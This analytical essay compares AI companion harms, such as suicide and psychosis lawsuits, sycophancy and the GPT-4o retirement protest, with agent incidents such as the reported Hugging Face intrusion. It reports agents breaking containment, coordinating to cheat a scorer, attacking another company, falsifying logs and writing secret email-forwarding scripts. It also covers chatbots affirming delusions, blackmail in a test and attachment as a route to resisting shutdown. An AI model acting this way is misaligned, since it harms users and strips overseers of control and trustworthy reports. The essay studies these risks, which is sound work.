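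The messages are strong evidence that the chatbot failed a boy in danger, but weaker evidence that he would have lived without it. Legal Newsline's *Orlando mom whose son took own life settles AI chatbot suit* reports that his parents had hired a therapist for him. A defendant could cite this as a sign that he was ill before he used the app. If his difficulties began after he downloaded it in April 2023, his mother could cite the therapist as a sign that the app had harmed him.

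No jury will decide between them, because Garcia settled with Character.AI, its founders and Google in January 2026. Judge Anne Conway had refused in 2025 to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds. The defendants settled four other families' cases at the same time as Garcia's, and the terms were not immediately available. A settlement isn't a finding about cause, since a company may settle because it expects to lose or to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial.

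Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Kentucky and Pennsylvania had sued the company that year. On 4 November the court approved rules for bidding on the business, as the company announced in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Character.AI kept its chatbots running while it looked for a buyer.

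The suit Adam Raine's parents filed against OpenAI was still among the company's legal troubles when Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* surveyed them in November 2026. His parents have produced chat logs in which, they say, ChatGPT validated his "most harmful and self-destructive thoughts". OpenAI disputes the cause of his death, so the case may depend more on how much ChatGPT's messages contributed to it than on their content.

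Lawyers for the family of Mathias Habib argue that people who were not already ill can also come to harm. Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide on 22 April 2026. His parents say he had no history of mental health problems and for nearly three years used ChatGPT only occasionally, for homework and hobbies. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports their account that he asked ChatGPT in January whether Stoicism was a cult, and that over the next three months it led him towards nihilism and bleak ideas about life and death. They say that 23 days before he died he asked it directly about ending his life, and that nobody alerted them.

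The family says police found no history of mental illness or family conflict and named the philosophical conversations as a contributing factor. If that is right, the case is unusually strong evidence that a chatbot can harm a healthy person. But this is one side's account of a police report, and teenagers often hide distress from their parents. The complete logs could show whether ChatGPT or the teenager first raised the dark themes.

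Several other suits against OpenAI don't fit the definition of companion harm, although tallies of chatbot deaths often include them:

- The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old woman with epilepsy, allege that ChatGPT guided her off her medication and encouraged her to keep this from her doctors. She died in February 2026. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* notes that the claims are unproven and that OpenAI has since withdrawn GPT-4o, the model she used, from its consumer app. The alleged injury came from bad medical advice, although the secrecy resembles the isolation that some companion users describe.
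- The widow of a man who died in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT failed to recognise the threat in the accused gunman's conversations. That would be a failure to prevent deliberate violence.
- A North Carolina man alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him. Prosecutors dropped the criminal case against her in April 2026 for lack of evidence.

A lawsuit over two deaths in Greenwich, Connecticut, involves something closer to companion harm. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, and the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT had deepened his mental health crisis. If they are right, companion harm can kill people who never used the chatbot, which weakens the claim that its victims are mostly users.

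The number of lawsuits is a poor guide to the number of deaths that chatbots cause. If 800 million ChatGPT users died by suicide at roughly the world average rate of 9 per 100,000 a year, there would be 72,000 deaths a year even if the chatbot had no effect, and some of those users would leave disturbing conversations behind. If ChatGPT raised the rate by 1%, it would cause 720 deaths a year, close to the 1,000 in the earlier expected-harm example, and the increase would be very hard to see in national statistics. If it lowered the rate by 1%, it would prevent 720 deaths a year, but these would not appear in court records.

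### Whether chatbots cause, worsen or accompany psychosis

Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, two of the plaintiffs whom Tech Justice Law represents, claim that ChatGPT made them psychotic. A California man with bipolar disorder makes a narrower claim in a July 2026 suit. He says he told ChatGPT about intense delusions he already had, and it drove him deeper into them, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*.

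The size of the risk depends on whether chatbots cause psychosis or worsen it. If they cause it, some people who would have stayed well become ill, and anyone who uses a chatbot may be at risk. If they worsen it, people who would have fallen ill anyway become more severely ill or take longer to recover. Chatbots might also do neither. People with psychosis have long built delusions around the technology of their time, such as radio and television, and some would now build them around a chatbot without being any more ill as a result.

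The best evidence is for chatbots making users' delusions worse. Sharma and colleagues found groups of conversations in which Claude agreed with users, over 30 to 50 or more exchanges, that they were targets of surveillance or a conspiracy. Claude treated coincidences and technical glitches as proof, used words like "CONFIRMED" and seldom suggested professional help, while the users' stories became more elaborate. Sharma and colleagues also cite 2025 work by the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard and colleagues, which linked long conversations with chatbots to delusions and later real-world harm. The feedback loop in Dohnány and colleagues' simulations also supports this.

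More than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI improve ChatGPT's replies to people in distress. The model should now respond with empathy to someone who describes a delusion, without affirming it. In OpenAI's example, a frightened user writes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts, and ChatGPT replies that no outside force can do this and asks whether they could talk to a doctor or friend. Clinicians could support this approach if they think agreement can strengthen a delusion, even if they doubt that a chatbot can create one in a healthy person.

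That stronger claim rests mostly on individual histories, which are hard to interpret. No one has a record of psychosis before their first episode, and first episodes often occur in early adulthood, when many people use chatbots heavily. Heavy use can also be a symptom. Someone who is becoming manic may stop sleeping and write to a chatbot all night, and a relative who later finds the messages may reasonably conclude that the chatbot use started the illness.

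For now, it is reasonable to believe that chatbots make some existing delusions worse, but it is still unclear whether they cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well. To help find out, doctors could check whether patients' heavy chatbot use began before their first symptoms, and whether first episodes have become more common among heavy users than among similar people who rarely use chatbots.

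### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through hacking exercises scored by an automated program. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible exercises. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what the agents did.

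*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, many of them about ways to cheat. About 700 agents then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Their written reasoning shows that agents joined despite recognising that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

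The agents seem to have attacked a company mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, rather than to steal answers. Their reasoning showed that they expected the program to reject answers reached by improper means. They were trying to get around this check, but as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never built it.

The incident did limited damage. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and exposed some private data and credentials for the company's internal messaging system. OpenAI maintains that the incident did not affect customer data or the availability of services. California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the incident on 16 November, alleging that the clean-up at Hugging Face took two weeks, according to the Czech news site Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích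 systémů*. OpenAI rejects the state's allegations as presented.

People regained control, although OpenAI did not notice the attack in time to stop it. Many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not establish, and activity fell sharply the next day. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI detected unusual activity only on 19 July, then traced the intrusion to its own agents and said so publicly on 21 July. OpenAI's own infrastructure was also affected, but the independent investigation did not cover that part.

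Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed some research and strengthened its security and monitoring after the attack. OpenAI also gave the outside investigators more than a thousand transcripts. They had so much material that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read it, although agents running that model had taken part in the attack. They saw no specific case in which the model lied to them, but weren't confident they would have noticed. The broad facts are less doubtful than the details, since Hugging Face discovered the attack independently.

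### Early loss of control or poor containment

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, calls the episode a "significant loss of control". He says in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* that the agents took over a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure and broke into Hugging Face. A United Nations scientific panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. OpenAI's agents arguably met that definition for several days in July, but they did not meet the stricter one that Bengio and colleagues use, because OpenAI regained control without extreme cost.

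OpenAI describes the agents' actions as an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the test. On this view, the company gave persistent systems impossible tasks, ran them in an environment with security gaps and monitored them too loosely. Better security would then fix most of the problem. The agents were also only trying to get a passing score, and many of them stopped when their runs ended.

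Poor containment explains how the agents got out, but not why hundreds of them then attacked another company. Some also risked failing their own exercises to gather information for the group. About 7% of the transcripts investigators evaluated contained false entries about what the agent had done. These falsifications were small and aimed at the scoring program, but people reviewing the incident had to rely on the same transcripts. Researchers therefore doubt that tighter security alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

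Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that compared with the incidents of six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She had read far more of the evidence than most commentators, and her comparison is useful as a judgment of how fast agents are changing. It is harder to use as a measure of how close they are to takeover. To take over, agents would also have to stay hidden from people looking for them, keep running after someone tried to shut them down, and gain power outside the company. The July agents did little to test whether they could do any of this, and these steps could be much harder than the ones they completed.

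Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, warned in September that a more capable swarm with similar behaviour could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would pass the $100 billion threshold for catastrophe in Saeri and colleagues' survey. The July incident is evidence mainly for his forecast of how agents would behave, not for his forecast of the damage.

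### Other agent incidents

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites over the summer. In both cases the agents reached real systems outside the developer, unlike the simulated attacks in laboratory tests.

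OpenAI published six further cases in September (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). In one, an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient". On 18 November the company disclosed another case, in which an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them. OpenAI suspected that the behaviour came from training meant to help the model resist malicious instructions, but wasn't sure.

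The totals vary widely with what people count. California's complaint alleges at least 80 cases in which OpenAI's agents exceeded their limits. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, which could be mostly trivial or include a few serious ones. OpenAI's September cases were the first under a new disclosure policy, so part of the apparent increase comes from companies looking harder and publishing more.

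People can also blame AI for events it had nothing to do with. After computer failures at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase in November, the US homeland security secretary said a contact in the technology industry thought superintelligence might be responsible. IBTimes UK reports ordinary explanations for three of the failures: a network-capacity problem at Microsoft, a router installation at the aviation agency and a software bug at the bank.

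### Comparing the two bodies of cases

In the Hugging Face incident, investigators know that the agents caused the damage but disagree about what it implies for the future. The injuries in the companion cases are far worse, but how much the chatbot contributed is often unclear. Someone ranking risks by harm done so far would put companion harm first, even after discounting many of the lawsuits. The agent incidents matter to the ranking mainly because they make some of the steps towards a larger loss of control less hypothetical.

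| | Companion harms | Agent incidents |
|---|---|---|
| People harmed | Total unknown. Lawsuits allege several deaths, and about 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week showed possible emotional reliance in October 2025 | No known deaths or injuries. Agents broke into Hugging Face and, in Anthropic's tests, three other organisations |
| Severity so far | From distress and regretted decisions to psychosis and death | Exposed data and credentials, and an alleged two weeks of clean-up at Hugging Face |
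| Reversibility | Deaths are final. Dependent or deluded users may recover, but the records seldom show whether they do | Companies regained control and can repair their systems, but can't make exposed data secret again |
| Certainty about cause | Low to moderate. Most claims are unproven, and some users were already ill | High that agents carried out the intrusions. People disagree about how far training, impossible tasks and weak security explain them |
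| Trend | More lawsuits, and more disempowering patterns in rated Claude conversations up to late 2025. OpenAI reports fewer bad replies | More incidents and more capable agents in 2026, but also more disclosure |

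## Whether companion harms are a form of misalignment or a route to loss of control

Companion harm and loss of control may be connected, although ranking them treats them as separate risks. A chatbot that reinforces a user's delusion may already be misaligned on a small scale. A more capable system could prevent people from shutting it down by exploiting their attachment to it. Many small losses of independence might also add up to an irreversible loss of control.

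### How training on approval produces flattery

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company explained the cause a week later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

To build an update, OpenAI trains a model that has already learned to predict text on examples of ideal responses. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, the training system scores them, and OpenAI adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

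The April update added a signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This signal could favour flattery, because people sometimes prefer agreeable replies. The update also included changes to memory and the use of fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

OpenAI's account doesn't give the weights of these signals, but an invented example shows how a shift in weight can reverse what a model learns:

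| | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---:|---:|
| Main signal, out of 10 | 8 | 6 |
| User approval, out of 10 | 4 | 9 |
| Total if approval counts for 20% | 7.2 | 6.6 |
| Total if approval counts for 40% | 6.4 | 7.2 |

At 20% training favours the honest reply, and at 40% it favours the flattering one, although nobody has told the model to flatter anyone.

OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. Its automated tests gave good results, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update on the basis of the favourable results, a decision it later called wrong.

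The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first, shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

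Dohnány and colleagues call this kind of mistake proxy failure. Developers can't directly measure what they value, so they train on a simpler stand-in, and the model gets better at the stand-in while doing worse on the real goal. A comforting reply can get a thumbs-up even if it strengthens the user's delusion over the following month. Training can also have side effects that are harder to foresee than flattery. Dohnány and colleagues cite a study in which training chatbots to give empathetic replies made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories and give incorrect information.

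### A small alignment failure

The day before the rollback, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". He pointed out that OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, has a section against sycophancy. On this view the update was misaligned in the ordinary sense, because OpenAI had written down what it wanted and got something else.

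Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, connects such failures to extinction. *AI-Induced Psychosis*, an unsigned August 2025 supplement on the website for his and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets out the argument. Chatbots can explain why flattering someone on the edge of psychosis is wrong, yet they do it anyway, even while their developers try to stop them. The concern is about this behavior, not about small social harms growing into large ones.

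In the supplement's thought experiment, a man called John agrees that flattery inflames psychosis, then tells his pre-psychotic friends that they are geniuses uncovering the secrets of the universe. Nobody should give John enormous power, even if his friends were already vulnerable and he is helpful to most people. The argument therefore doesn't depend on whether chatbots can make a healthy person psychotic, which is still unsettled.

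One of its examples is Allan Brooks, whom a chatbot had drawn into a delusion. He got out partly by asking a second chatbot, which quickly identified the first one's claims as baseless. But when journalists at The New York Times tested the second chatbot, they found that it could behave the same way as the first. So a model that responds sensibly at the start of a conversation may not do so later.

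The supplement concedes that there is no sign that chatbots plan to cause psychosis. For example, when a hedge fund manager fell under ChatGPT's influence, it didn't try to get him to pay vulnerable people to chat with it. The supplement also concedes that companies will probably reduce the problem eventually, but predicts that their patches will hide the symptom without removing the cause.

This prediction makes the argument hard to test, because persistent sycophancy supports the claim that companies can't control what they train, while a decline counts as a patch. On OpenAI's own tests, sycophancy fell from 14.5% of replies with GPT-4o to less than 6% with GPT-5. A fairer test would check whether training against flattery in ordinary chats also reduces it in long, delusional ones and makes models more honest in other work, such as when an agent records its own actions. If the improvement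 spread that far, it would be evidence against the claim that patches only hide symptoms.

The supplement also overstates how hard companies had tried. It concedes that by August 2025 the companies had announced little about psychosis specifically, and only four months had passed since the GPT-4o rollback.

### Incentives and product decisions

A critic of the alignment argument can reply that the chatbot did what people wanted, since users pressed thumbs-up on responses they liked and the company trained the model to produce more like them. Part of the behaviour may also have come from an instruction OpenAI wrote. According to the supplement, the system prompt of 25 April included the instruction to "try to match the user's vibe". Its replacement, three days later, included an instruction to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

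Yudkowsky has blamed incentives. In a New York Times interview excerpted by Longreads (2025), he asked what a person slowly going insane looks like to a corporation, and answered, "It looks like an additional monthly user." Critics have accused OpenAI of deliberately tuning GPT-4o for engagement. Gizmodo reports that the company denies this.

Misalignment and company incentives can both explain companion harms, but they apply to different cases. If a company instructs a companion to act jealous so that lonely customers stay longer, the model is following instructions and the company is at fault. The April update was different because OpenAI's own rules discouraged the resulting behavior. The manipulative farewells in the earlier audit of companion apps could have either cause.

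The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. Liability or regulation can change what a company chooses to build, but engineers would still need a way to make a model care about a user's wellbeing when they can measure only approval. Incentives still affect that technical problem, because a company that profits from engagement has less reason to look for cases where approval and wellbeing differ.

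Even a complete cure for flattery might not help with more capable systems. OpenAI detected the April failure within days because hundreds of millions of people were using the model and could see its flattery. It could then restore the old version in a day. A more capable system's failures might go undetected if it behaves well whenever it detects a test. In the blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 behaved well more often when it detected a test. A system might also do irreversible damage before anyone can withdraw it.

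The most widely applicable lesson from the episode may be the mistake in OpenAI's decision-making. Experienced testers had doubts they couldn't quantify, and the company let good metrics outweigh them. OpenAI has since committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or sycophancy even when the metrics look good. A habit of taking testers' doubts seriously would be useful whether the next problem is flattery or a concealed plan.

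### Attachment as a means of resisting shutdown

An AI system could use its operators' affection to pursue aims they would oppose. It might learn what an engineer fears and values, gain her trust until she relies on it, and ask for small favours. Later it could ask her to ignore a warning or share a password. The persuasion experiments make this more credible, though they tested only short conversations with strangers. The Delphi study also included manipulation under dangerous capabilities, the category its experts ranked highest for severity.

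GPT-4o's retirement is the closest thing to a real test of whether users' attachment to a model can interfere with a decision to switch it off. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when GPT-5 replaced it, but restored it for paying customers within days after they protested. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove the model on 13 February, and it did so. The protest helped keep the model in ChatGPT for about six more months.

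The second campaign's petition drew over 21,000 signatures, and one woman told the BBC that she was in tears over the "death" of her AI husband, Barry, according to Small's *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model* (2026). *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o Model* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that others threatened to cancel their subscriptions and wrote to OpenAI investors such as Microsoft and SoftBank. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes people who tried to recreate the model for themselves.

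OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If ChatGPT had 200 million daily users, that would be 200,000 people, too few to prevail by numbers but enough to protest loudly. The percentage also depends on who could choose the model, and OpenAI had brought it back only for paying customers.

Attachment was one motive among several. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 posts from 381 accounts during the first protest. About 27% of the posts expressed a relationship with the model, and 13% described dependence on it for work or other practical tasks. One person wrote that "without the 4o", a companion named Rui was no longer Rui. A creative professional who saw the model as a business partner complained that losing it without notice hurt the business.

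Lai also found that posts mentioning a loss of choice were more likely than others to demand rights (27.7% against 14.9%), but not significantly more likely to express grief or attachment. People who objected to an imposed change might have protested over any product they relied on.

A larger study, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), found a similar mixture over a longer period. It collected 61,846 posts by 6,270 accounts in 38 languages, from August 2025 to March 2026. Among the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, about 37% cited trust or a relationship, 31% the model's style and the quality of its replies, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. A post could count towards two reasons. Wu classified the posts with GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model in dispute.

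Both samples include only people who chose to post under a campaign's hashtag, so they can't show how many GPT-4o users felt this way. People can also exaggerate grief for effect in public posts, as Lai acknowledges.

### Attachment without a plan

Some people saw the protest as a warning about loss of control. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who argued that a model optimised for emotional attunement can influence its users to oppose its retirement, and that their attachment is therefore a safety concern. A member of OpenAI's technical staff wrote more bluntly, in a since-deleted post that Wu quotes, "4o is an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon."

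The protest has two possible explanations. GPT-4o might have pursued its own survival by recruiting defenders across many conversations. Or people might have liked the warm, agreeable model OpenAI trained and complained when the company took it away. Lai and Wu studied what users posted rather than what the model had written to them, so their work can't show which explanation is right. But the second accounts for everything they found without assuming that the model had a hidden plan.

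Researchers could look for signs of a plan in the chat logs. A strategic model might bring up its retirement unprompted, urge users to campaign against it, and press harder on those with influence at OpenAI. It might also drop the subject when it detected a test. A model that only consoled upset users or agreed with their complaints would be showing the sycophancy people already knew about.

*The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) describes behaviour that falls between these possibilities, in which chatbot personas get users to promote certain interests, including by causing more such personas to "awaken". Most of these cases didn't involve psychosis, and some seemed benign. A persona could spread this way without understanding that it was spreading, as a chain letter does.

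OpenAI says that feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o directly shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that users can now adjust ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm. If people defend the models they love and companies copy the traits those people defend, later models will tend to have those traits without any model trying to preserve them. This selection could gradually make it harder for companies to remove a harmful trait that users enjoy.

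Still, OpenAI kept control throughout. It brought GPT-4o back to satisfy customers but could have refused, and it later retired the model over their objections. The company also wasn't trying to stop a dangerous system in an emergency, when a delay of six months, or even six hours, might matter a great deal.

Attachment could contribute to loss of control only if it affected people who can influence oversight, such as engineers, executives, officials or a large bloc of voters, and changed what they do when they have good reason to stop the system. Even then, a system might have easier methods. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did not try to charm anyone, and Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the fictional executive.

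### The defence of chatbot relationships

Many of GPT-4o's users would deny that they had become tools of a machine. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) presents its members as a coalition of users and developers, and accuses OpenAI of breaking promises about how long the model would stay available. Some people in Lai's sample credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression. Wu cites interviews by Skjuve and colleagues with 18 Replika users, who found the relationships rewarding and valued a companion that seemed accepting and didn't judge them.

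These reports are weak evidence of lasting benefit, since people who dislike a companion usually stop using it and don't volunteer for interviews. But the reports should count as evidence of what users value. An adult can reasonably prefer a conversation with a chatbot to an evening alone, just as she can prefer a novel to a party. The loneliness experiments partly support that choice, since participants did feel less lonely after a chat.

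Treating her loyalty as proof of manipulation would also be circular. If every defence of a chatbot counted as a symptom of its influence, no user could ever be right to disagree with its critics. People have campaigned to bring back cancelled television series without anyone supposing that the programmes had manipulated them. Some complaints about GPT-5 were practical. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who cried all morning over a lost friend, but also an English-speaking user who found that the new version struggled with reasoning.

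Removing a companion can itself cause harm. Lai discusses earlier research on two companion services, Replika and Soulmate. Replika's users experienced the removal of erotic role-play in 2023 as their companion's death. When Soulmate shut down, some users tried to recreate their companions elsewhere, while others grieved for them as lost for good. A regulator that ordered a company to withdraw a popular companion overnight might therefore harm some of the people it meant to protect. Lai recommends archives, optional access to old models and ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new one.

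Companions could also help people make friends. A chatbot that a shy person trusts could encourage him to join a club, rehearse an invitation with him and ask afterwards how it went. A company could sell this as a healthier product, and a monthly subscriber who chats less costs less to serve. But training on the approval signal that distorted GPT-4o would tend to discourage this behaviour, since people may not reward a companion for telling them that they are wrong or should log off.

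The defence is strongest when a user knows what the product is, keeps other relationships and can leave without pressure. It is weaker for a child, for a person whose delusion the chatbot reinforces, and for anyone whose companion uses guilt to keep them talking. In those cases, the user's satisfaction is a poor test of whether the relationship is good for them.

### Small losses that accumulate

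Loss of control could also happen without any system manipulating its overseers. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. In a decisive catastrophe, an event such as a takeover by a superintelligent system abruptly destroys or disempowers humanity. In an accumulative one, smaller disruptions interact and weaken society over time, until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

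Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a related process in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes, fight and create. If AI takes over those roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want, and people have less power to make them respond. Each loss of human influence makes further losses harder to resist. This can happen without any AI system planning a takeover, and every step may look sensible to the company or government that takes it.

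In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) make the more modest claim that existing AI could be an "existential risk factor" through its effects on the balance of power and on the information people rely on. Toby Ord uses this term for something that may not threaten humanity's future by itself but makes a catastrophe more likely or harder to respond to. The usual example is a war between great powers, which could push countries to build or use weapons of mass destruction. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen call their claim a hypothesis. They trace causal paths but do not try to measure how much risk each one adds.

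One of those paths involves large technology companies. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen note that such companies harm users, including by putting their mental health at risk, but can be hard for states to regulate. When Australia proposed in 2021 to make platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine. A company whose AI companion was the closest confidant of millions of people could make a more painful threat. Its customers might then press their government to give way, as GPT-4o's users pressed OpenAI.

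In any of these accounts, companions would matter much only if their effects were widespread and lasting. The Oxford trial lasted a month, which is too short to rule out a slow change over ten years, but its results don't support the idea that companions are already wearing down the general population.

The effects would also have to weaken abilities that people need to govern themselves. Loneliness harms people, but it doesn't necessarily stop them from voting or noticing that a government has become unaccountable. Handing moral and political judgments to a chatbot, or habitually trusting one company's model over every other source, would be more relevant. The Claude records contain examples of people delegating judgment, but no evidence that this has changed an institution.

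Small losses also add up only if they are in the same direction. Some people may become more passive because of a companion, while others may gain the confidence to speak in public. The GPT-4o campaign counts against the expectation of passivity, since attached users organised across dozens of languages and challenged a powerful company. It fits the worry better if their goal of keeping a particular AI system in service matters more than their ability to organise.

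Finally, the change would have to be hard to reverse. A company can redesign its chatbot, as OpenAI did after April 2025. It would be much harder to change a generation that had grown up with companions, or a government that relied on the company behind them. The accumulation argument is therefore more plausible over decades than over the five years the Delphi panel considered, though it is also least certain over that longer period.

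### Consequences for the ranking

Sharing a cause with misalignment doesn't make companion harm larger. A user who loses a month to a delusion suffers the same harm whether the chatbot was misaligned or the company wanted more engagement. The shared cause is a reason to study sycophancy, which researchers can observe in millions of conversations and try to fix without waiting for a catastrophe. How useful that research is depends on whether the fixes work in more capable systems.

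The other two arguments could raise companion harm in a ranking, because they would attribute some of the expected deaths from loss of control to it. In the earlier invented example, companions cause 10,000 deaths over ten years. Suppose that loss of control has a 1% chance of killing 8 billion people in the same period, which is 80 million expected deaths. If attachment to chatbots were responsible for 1/8,000 of that risk, it would add 10,000 expected deaths and double the companion total. If it were responsible for 1/100, it would add 800,000.

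These extra deaths already belong to the total for loss of control, so including them under both headings would count them twice. They could bring companion harm closer to loss of control in the ranking but would almost never put it ahead. They could matter more for deciding where to spend money, since limiting manipulative companions might be a cheap way to reduce the risk of loss of control.

Nobody has measured the share, and it would differ greatly between companion harms. A chatbot's failure to help a suicidal teenager is terrible but gives an AI system no power over anyone else. Manipulation of officials and widespread dependence on one company's model are much more plausible routes to loss of control. Someone persuaded by these arguments should rank those two higher, and judge the suicides and most of the loneliness by the harm they do to the people involved.

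## How companies and laws assign risks to tiers

Companies and legislatures have had to rank these risks while researchers still disagree about them. Their policy documents show which harms can delay a release, which ones a company only tests for, and which ones give an injured person the right to sue, though they can't settle which danger is larger.

### The removal of persuasion from OpenAI's framework

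OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which potentially catastrophic capabilities the company monitors and what it must do when a model acquires them. The first version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, covered risks that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or kill or severely harm many people. It tracked cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, model autonomy and persuasion. A model would have reached the critical level for persuasion if its output could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests.

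The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), took persuasion off the list in April 2025. It sets the bar for severe harm at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI now tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria:

- Plausible: someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
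- Measurable: tests can show how close a model is to being able to cause the harm.
- Severe: a plausible scenario reaches the threshold of thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars.
- Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools available in 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure could remedy it.

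Three capabilities meet all five of OpenAI's criteria: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A lower tier, the Research Categories, covers capabilities that OpenAI thinks could contribute to severe harm but does not yet track.

OpenAI says it removed persuasion because persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" and many of them need solutions at the level of society. It doesn't specify which criterion they fail. The company addresses these risks through its Model Spec, bans the use of its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigates influence operations.

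Persuasion is probably measurable, since researchers have already measured it in trials with tens of thousands of people. The risk's novelty is more doubtful, because propagandists and canvassers were changing minds long before 2021, though not as cheaply as chatbots can. Its severity is hard to judge because nobody knows how to convert a manipulated election into deaths or dollars.

The last criterion, which favours sudden or irreparable harm, matters most for companion harm. OpenAI's threshold of thousands of casualties doesn't require them to happen together. The 720 chatbot-related suicides a year in the earlier hypothetical calculation would total more than 2,000 in three years. Each death would be immediate and final, but the total would grow slowly enough for the company to notice and change the product. Dependence and isolation develop even more slowly, and people often recover from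 them. The criterion therefore places most companion harm lower before anyone considers the number of victims. It could also exclude the gradual erosion of human influence that some researchers regard as a form of loss of control, unless they could show that it would be irreversible.

Loss of control isn't a separate tracked category either. OpenAI tracks self-improvement partly because very fast progress could outrun people's ability to control a system. But it places self-replication, resistance to shutdown, deliberate underperformance in tests and the sabotage of safeguards among the Research Categories, in some cases because it considers the scenarios too immature to track more closely. Persuasion is in neither tier, although one form of it appears in the definition of another Research Category, long-range autonomy. That definition covers attacks in which a model tricks people into helping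 it, such as by deceiving an engineer to get her password. Deceiving a lonely customer to keep him talking doesn't count towards any catastrophe category.

### The dispute over the removal

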